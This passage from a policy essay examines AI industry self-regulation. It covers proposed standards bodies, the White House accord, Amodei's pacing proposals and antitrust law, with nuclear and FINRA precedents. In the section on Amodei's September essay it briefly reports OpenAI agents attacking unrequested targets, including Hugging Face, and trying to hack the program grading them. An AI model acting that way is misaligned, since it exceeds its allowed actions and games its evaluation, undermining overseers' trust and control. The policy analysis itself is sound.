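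Sharing information among companies is also different from reporting it to the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated public authority. The Forum's agreement does not require such notice, and the Forum does not inspect its members. Its record does show that competitors can exchange sensitive information without giving up trade secrets, which any more ambitious body would also have to make possible.

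### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published a plan for such a body on July 14, 2026. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokerage firms at the industry's expense and under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis describes a process that would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer lets people download it. Weaker models are exempt.
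2. The developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. It also looks for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness.
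5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", the government requires frontier models to pass them before developers can deploy them in the United States.

The companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them private, so developers could not tune their models to pass. It would encourage developers to publish technical details, vet key employees and fund safety research. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

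On paper, this body would be more independent than INPO. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The plan also relies partly on companies' desire for status, since Hassabis expects them to want the "frontier" label as a sign that their models matter.

The idea won support quickly. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Hassabis had a different reason for backing it, since he presents voluntary testing as the first stage of a federal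 requirement.

For a few weeks, federal support for the body seemed possible. Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under that proposal, the SEC would have overseen the new body. Kahn notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organization and supervise it.

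### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The federal plan for a public-private body stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report by the technology news site The Information that the White House had drafted an executive order to set up the body, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies had wanted federal oversight, so a plan without a regulator was not their first choice.

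OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). No report of a launch had appeared by early December.

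According to 李, SAFA would have four main jobs:

- support outside testing of models before companies deploy them
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The third job could be valuable because AI companies have made many promises in general language, and an auditor can't check a promise until somebody has decided what would count as keeping it. INPO did comparable work when it turned "excellence" into written objectives that an inspection team could apply.

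The working group also has not settled how membership would work or which models would count as frontier models. It doesn't expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open-weight models in the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. The group is debating whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add more tests. Nobody has decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

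The group has discussed candidates for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list.

Stan reports that the plan also doesn't specify enforcement powers, which is the most important gap. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. Without a comparable penalty, SAFA would look more like the DNA suppliers' consortium. SAFA's reported jobs also don't include coordinating a slowdown, the most ambitious part of Hassabis's plan.

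Five days after the SAFA report, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two executives who had opposed the draft order thus accepted a voluntary pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

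*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." But the accord creates no legal duty, and its layers mostly concern how each company polices itself. SAFA could supply some of what is missing, particularly a common way to decide which outside auditors are competent.

### Amodei's race to the top

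Amodei has a different theory of how voluntary action spreads, which does not need a joint body. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls it the "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it can still succeed commercially, and so puts pressure on its competitors to copy it. The phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

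The pressure comes largely from hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some safety practice, according to Amodei, who asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety research also spreads, because competitors can adopt techniques that work.

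It is hard to know how strong this effect is. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework, which is a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. This timing fits Amodei's account, but governments were also asking companies for such policies then. Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence over its competitors when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

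By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that investing in safety and setting an example were enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build the next generation of AI, and which Amodei believes has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

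The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier AI company gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would look at how a company trains its models as well as at the finished product. Amodei points to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.
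2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while recognizing how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei calls this "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In Amodei's view, slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

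Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. It can't take the second step alone, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. So even by a leading proponent's account, self-regulation can make a company's promises easier to check, but companies can't set the pace for the whole industry without government help.

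### Voluntary rules as a bridge to law

Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on the earlier essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal and Hassabis's to two existing agencies. Amodei wants a body like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block models from its first day, whereas Hassabis wants one like FINRA that would begin with voluntary testing. Both want the United States to lead and to regulate only the small class of models that could do catastrophic harm.

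Amodei's November essay outlines possible legislation built on five principles:

- **Risk assessment requirements** for models that companies release commercially.
- **Testing and auditing.**
- **Embedded evaluators,** which would turn Anthropic's voluntary commitment into a duty for its competitors too.
- **Speed limits** to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing the frontier,** or controlling how fast the most capable models advance.

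Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, and hopes to formalize them over time. This is the most persuasive form of the argument that self-regulation can lead to law. A company that has worked with embedded evaluators for a year can tell legislators what access evaluators need and what the arrangement costs, and its competitors will find it harder to claim that the idea is impractical. The argument is weaker for the last two principles, because a company that tests a speed limit on itself learns little about what happens when every company has to obey one.

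Other supporters may be content with voluntary commitments. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, after the White House accord, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law, but they set no date. Companies have since made more voluntary promises. In December, several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

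In the essay, Hassabis names a condition for moving to compulsory rules but does not say who would decide that the tests are "effective and robust" enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily was understandable, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. DNA suppliers' experience supports Bengio's view, since the American rules still do not cover private laboratories twenty years after the first consortium formed.

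## The case against leaving the rules to the companies

Other critics are less patient than Bengio, and they raise two objections. The law-first objection is that companies can write good safety standards and still drop them when they become expensive, so the standards need a law behind them from the beginning. The antimonopoly objection is that letting a few dominant firms write an industry's rules gives them too much power. They can use the rules against smaller competitors, and nobody chose them to decide how fast AI should advance, even if they decide well.

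The two objections can conflict. A law requiring every developer to meet the standards of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the law-first critics much of what they ask for, but it would also be close to what antimonopoly critics fear most.

### Standards without a law behind them

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay within five days. Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The proposals would also benefit the company commercially by making competitors adopt testing that it already does.

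Much of Karpf's case concerns embedded evaluators. The bank supervisors that Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it, and a bank that defies them risks heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. The money to match that salary will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic, but evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply to join the company. Karpf likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

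The point about authority is stronger than the point about pay. Government bank examiners also earn less than many of the people they examine, and some later go to work for banks. INPO eases this pay problem by borrowing engineers, who keep their own jobs while on loan.

The Enron comparison also supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Karpf draws. American law already required public companies to have outside auditors. But Enron chose Andersen as its auditor, and in 2000 it paid Andersen more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting such side work and creating a board, under SEC supervision, to inspect auditors. A law requiring AI companies to admit evaluators would need similar rules about who selects and pays them.

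That month, Bill Gates also said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, spoke against it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan.

Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress on September 24 to regulate AI immediately. Their letter cites the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and incidents that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged. According to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026), they want experts to lead federal oversight of safety tests and standards, and people free of pressure to maximize profit to make the critical safety decisions. They also want the government to lead the response to incidents and publish its findings, which would be a big change from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members mostly share such information with one another.

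Proponents can fairly answer that they want a law too, so Karpf's claim that Amodei would trust the industry to regulate itself is too strong. They have a better reply in Kahn's point that the Trump administration may accept nothing stronger than a private body.

But a private body can make a law seem less urgent, which weakens that reply. The White House has reportedly put off doing more until the companies agree on standards. Companies that support regulation in general have also sometimes opposed specific bills. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it.

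A law would not guarantee independence either. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticizes the federal government's early AI oversight as "led by industry-centered expertise" and cites, among other examples, the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research and testing. If officials depend on the leading companies to tell them what is dangerous, the companies can influence the law as easily as they can influence a private code.

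### Rules that hurt competitors

Antimonopoly critics distrust the companies' motives for cooperating. Several companies have sought an antitrust exemption, a law that would shield specified cooperation between competitors from competition suits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides real leadership.

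A safety standard can hurt smaller firms simply by being expensive. If the required tests cost several million dollars, Google could easily afford them, but a startup might have to give up a product. Hassabis's plan exempts weaker models, but small developers would lose that protection once they built a model good enough to compete with the leaders.

Open-weight developers have a more basic problem. A standard might require a company to be able to withdraw or repair a model after release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The rule would be a sensible precaution, but it would exclude open-weight models without naming them and remove some of the cheapest competition to the companies that wrote it. Most open-weight developers would be outside SAFA's first round, and by the time they joined, the rules might be hard to change.

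An agreement among companies to slow down could also be a disguised agreement to limit output. Training a new frontier model is very expensive, and each company does it largely because the others do. If they all waited, they would save money, the leader would keep its lead, and customers would pay the same subscription for products that improved more slowly. Such a pact is hard to judge from outside, partly because every company could sincerely believe that the delay made people safer.

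These suspicions have some basis in history. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Steel conduit makers, who argued that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. The proposal lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability.

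American carmakers allegedly cooperated to hold back a safety improvement. They had agreed to share their work on pollution controls, supposedly for the public's benefit. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay the controls. The companies settled that year without admitting the allegation.

There was much less reason to worry that companies would use INPO's standards to take customers from rivals. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state regulators set, so an operator could not use a strict inspection standard to win another's customers. AI companies sell similar products to the same people, so the nuclear precedent makes an AI standards body look better than it should in this respect.

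The antimonopoly objection, however, applies even if everyone behaves well. An honest, well-run private body could decide to hold back a model for six months, and this would affect patients, businesses and governments that had no part in the decision. Kennedy's complaint about the biologists at Asilomar applies more strongly to companies that profit from the result.

### What antitrust law allows

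Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which courts read as those that restrain it unreasonably. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an AI company that slows down for safety on its own does not violate section 1, because it has made no agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. But they treat a few kinds, typically agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

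Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards, because a common standard can help buyers compare products and help products work together. A standards body can still be liable if its members abuse it. In 1982, the Supreme Court upheld liability for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers after volunteers with ties to one company used the society's boiler code to make a competitor's safety device look dangerous. SAFA would need to guard against such abuse, since company employees would presumably help interpret its standards.

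Sharing threat data is easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to slow down. A company that receives a warning can still decide what to build, when to release it and how much to charge, and its customers get a better product. The companies would face legal risk mainly if they also exchanged prices, costs or launch plans.

By contrast, a joint slowdown deliberately reduces what customers can buy. Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

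The risk to the companies depends on how a pausing arrangement is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and pauses work if the model fails. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme, and most of the pausing arrangements below are among them.

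| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Companies exchange reports of attacks and jailbreaks | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and launch plans |
| Companies adopt a common safety test | Usually manageable, if the process is fair and evidence supports the test |
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger a pause | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
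| Companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court could find the agreement illegal per se |
| A statute makes every developer stop at a set threshold | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead notes that a pause works best if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defectors, but that these same features are the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A private body looks more like a cartel the more effectively it binds its members, so the two objections are hard to meet at once without government help.

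On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on September 12, the day Amodei published the essay, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

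The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". On the public evidence, the case looks hard to win. Four executives endorsing an idea on the same day is not obviously a contract, and the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to show more than similar behavior since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). But a company that loses an antitrust suit pays triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't. A cautious company lawyer might well advise against a joint pause even without expecting to lose in court.

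### The Banks-Schiff bill

Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill on the subject, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on July 23.

The bill covers six kinds of risk. They include theft of a model by China or another listed country, help with biological and other weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control or shut down. The remaining two are AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of those harms, and certain weaknesses to unauthorized access. For these risks, the bill would allow two kinds of cooperation:

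- **Exchanging information or assistance.** Companies could do this in good faith for an AI security purpose, without notifying anyone.
- **Agreeing to delay or limit AI.** Companies could jointly hold back its release, use, development, training or testing. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

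In both cases, security would have to be the exclusive purpose, and no more than an insubstantial part of the conduct could serve another aim. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so companies could still be sued and would have to prove in court that they qualified. The attorney general could also seek an injunction against cooperation likely to increase AI security risks overall.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and calls it "narrowly tailored". It does not mention agreements to slow development. It also describes an explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization and boycotts, but in the bill that ban applies only to exchanging information.

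The gap probably matters little for price-fixing, which would fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. Boycotts are a more serious concern because the bill does not specify whose AI the companies may agree to limit. Large cloud providers could arguably agree not to host a competitor's open-weight model and call this a security measure. They would still have to prove their purpose, but a small developer might not survive until the end of the case.

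The notices would also be secret, because the bill exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act and gives officials no discretion to release them. INPO's argument that secrecy encourages candor does not apply to such notices, and it is hard to see why the public should not know that the leading AI companies have agreed to delay a technology. The department also does not have to approve an agreement before it begins, and the bill includes no waiting period.

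Supporters of the bill include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They mainly argue that fear of antitrust suits stops companies from doing things almost everybody wants them to do. An article in Lawfare calls this dangerous in an industry that already has an incentive to skimp on safety, and suggests using the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks as a model. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI adds that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once cooperation carries no legal risk.

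This is a good argument for the part of the bill on exchanging information, although the Frontier Model Forum's members already share some threat data without an exemption. It is a weaker argument for the part on delays, because there antitrust law deters conduct that could hurt customers.

The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). A House version, H.R. 9914, has supporters in both parties. Senators also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense policy bill at one stage in 2026 (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Antitrust experts were still debating in November whether Congress should create one. S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

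Two Republican senators rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies at a Judiciary Committee hearing on September 15, according to a Politico report reproduced in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status", and Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would consent to an exemption.

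Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent, since an exemption would cover the time until a law passed, which could take years, though his suspicion is understandable. The companies may have hurt their case by asking for too much. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver that would only let them talk to each other.

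### Safeguards that might satisfy both sides

Few people in this debate oppose all cooperation on safety, and several doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for one before starting. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint work than the debate suggests.

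In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance to either an exemption or guidance, arguing that the major developers have shown they will not act safely by themselves.

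Several of the experts favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. The letters have an advantage over the Banks-Schiff bill, because the department examines a particular plan before the companies carry it out and then publishes its letter. But a letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has also asked for official guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has asked the agencies for clearer rules on safety testing and standards. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

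The mostly independent board that Hassabis wants would answer part of the antimonopoly objection, but smaller developers, open-weight developers and customers would also need a real say, which INPO's advisory council does not give outsiders. A 2004 federal law is a usable template. It limits the damages a standards body can face, provided the body notifies the government and its procedures are open and balanced, with due process and a right of appeal. The limit does not cover the companies that take part.

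Open records are more difficult, because publishing a new jailbreak or the details of a private test would help people who want to misuse the models. The body could keep those secret and still publish its standards, votes and reasons, and whether any delay had been agreed. Companies have much less legitimate reason to hide their votes than to hide a vulnerability they have not yet fixed. Publishing these records would give the attorneys general much of the openness they want about incidents and let a rejected developer see why it had failed.

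Government supervision would do the most to answer both objections. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, so brokers have to obey FINRA but can also challenge it. Supervision can also help protect an industry's self-regulator from antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made members cut their direct telephone lines to a broker without giving the broker a hearing. The Supreme Court denied the exchange antitrust immunity, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In 1975 the Court granted immunity for the exchange's fixed commission rates, which the SEC supervised.

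Karpf, the attorneys general, Amodei and Hassabis all want some public enforcement, so they could probably accept a body whose rules a federal agency had to approve and could rewrite. Felstead also thinks that any protection for joint safety work should be narrow, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide collusion.

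## Whether a regulator stands behind the industry's rules

Unlike INPO, the NRC can close a reactor, because nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC license. The agency also licenses control room operators individually. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO pressed the utility for more than two years with little result until the NRC shut the reactors down.

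### The Peach Bottom shutdown

The Philadelphia Electric Company had two working reactors at Peach Bottom. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote a 12-page letter about the plant to Robert Harrison, who chaired a special committee of the utility's board. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC, and this put an unusually candid INPO document into public files.

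By Pate's account, an INPO team found clear evidence in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. The team told the two top executives that supervision, standards and accountability were weak. INPO returned a year later, earlier than usual, and put the plant in the lowest of its five categories. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate met Everett privately after operators mishandled a control rod. The plant had not trained them on similar mistakes elsewhere. At the next evaluation, that October, INPO found enough improvement to raise the rating by one step.

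The NRC was unhappy too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a string of operator errors and criticized its managers as defensive. The agency's chairman met Everett privately in November.

Late that year the utility hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to the utility's managers about how operators behaved, and when nothing changed, they told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned on March 24, 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. One week later the agency ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refueling. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency issued the order because it no longer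 had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

The company interviewed its staff and contractors, and the results made a stack of paper about seven inches thick. At least one person described a time when everybody in the control room was asleep. Others described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when only one person was in the control room while the reactors were at power. Neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's resident inspectors had discovered any of this.

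INPO intervened most forcefully after the shutdown. The company's first recovery plan mainly blamed the operators. Pate told the board's committee in August 1987 that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. INPO gave the plant its lowest rating again that autumn. When an INPO team presented its findings from a visit to headquarters, Everett asked, in effect, why they were raising these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to let INPO read the interviews, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts.

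In the letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, but that apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. INPO asked the company to give the letter to every director, the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the NRC's chairman.

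Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but also that management accepted full responsibility. Both Austin and Everett left their posts within months. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that the NRC's staff also proposed penalties for individual shift crew members. The commission did not vote to allow a restart until 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million. That sum included its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

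### Whether INPO could have worked alone

INPO clearly could not force changes at Peach Bottom on its own. Everett had received the worst rating INPO gives, several letters and a private visit from its president. INPO's remaining threat was to make insurance harder to get, but the plant's insurer had been entitled to INPO's evaluation reports since November 1984. The insurer presumably knew about the 1985 rating, and the plant kept running. This threat also depends partly on the government, since the NRC requires operators to carry property insurance.

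The NRC's milder measures, which were a critical report, a fine and a meeting with its chairman, failed just as INPO's ratings and letters had. The shutdown order worked because a closed plant lost money every day and could reopen only with the agency's consent. The $1.25 million fine was about half of one percent of what the shutdown cost. A regulator that could only impose fines of that size might have had little more success than INPO.

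The NRC also rejected the company's attempt to blame the operators, but INPO still contributed something that the license could not. It had traced the trouble back to headquarters in great detail, and it kept objecting to a plan that might have satisfied the NRC. Pate complained that the company was adding monitors and review committees because it thought the NRC wanted them, which would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. A regulator can easily cause this problem without noticing. But INPO's criticism was much harder to ignore than the same criticism had been in 1986, because the company now needed permission to restart and the NRC would read what INPO wrote. Rees, who generally admires INPO, also thinks its influence depends on the regulator behind it.

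Peach Bottom is only one case, so it can't show how often INPO succeeds on its own. INPO keeps its ratings private, so outsiders don't hear about it when a chief executive fixes a plant after a bad rating, and the public record is bound to contain more failures than successes. Peach Bottom does show that peer pressure doesn't work on every company, and one company that resists it is enough to cause an accident.

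A regulator that licenses a plant also won't necessarily use that power to close it. In 2007 security guards slept on duty at the same plant, and the NRC did not close it. A sleeping guard is less immediately dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator, which is a fair reason for the different response, although the Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that there was no apparent reason. Still, the NRC had a good deal of discretion in both cases.

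### What the SEC does for FINRA

FINRA, Hassabis's model for an AI standards body, has more power over its members than INPO does, and nearly all of that power comes from federal law.

In 1938 Congress let associations of brokers register with the SEC and discipline their own members. Brokers could stay out of FINRA's predecessor, although its members could give one another better prices than they gave outsiders. Since 1983 the law has required almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Expulsion from FINRA therefore puts most brokers out of business, whereas a company expelled from a voluntary association can keep operating.

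The SEC also controls FINRA's rules. FINRA has to file each proposed rule with the commission, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them. It can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. The SEC inspects FINRA and can punish it for failing to enforce the rules.

A broker that FINRA penalizes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without a government agency's review. An AI standards body with the legal power to keep a model off the market would probably face the same challenge, so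 it would need a supervising agency for legal as well as practical reasons.

Even under SEC supervision, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering the fraud he ran from the same company. FINRA said it had no authority over the advisory business where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority, but it also missed the fraud despite repeated tips. An AI body that covered only the models companies release could similarly miss problems with the models they use internally.

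SAFA, the AI companies' planned body, would have much less behind it than either INPO or FINRA. Its design could still change, but this is how the three compare on what news reports have described so far:

| | INPO | FINRA | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms join? | No law requires it, but every licensed operator has joined | Yes, by federal law, with few exceptions | No; the founders have not settled who can join |
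| Who approves the rules? | INPO, under a board of member companies' executives | The SEC, for most rules | No public body |
| Who can stop a firm? | The NRC | FINRA, subject to SEC review, or the SEC itself | Nobody, under the reported plan |
| Where can a firm appeal? | To INPO's own leadership | To the SEC, then a federal court | The reports describe no appeal |

INPO has managed as a self-regulator without compulsory membership or official approval of its rules because a separate agency already licensed every member. SAFA also lacks compulsory membership and official approval, and it has no such licensing agency unless existing law provides a substitute.

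### What the law already allows

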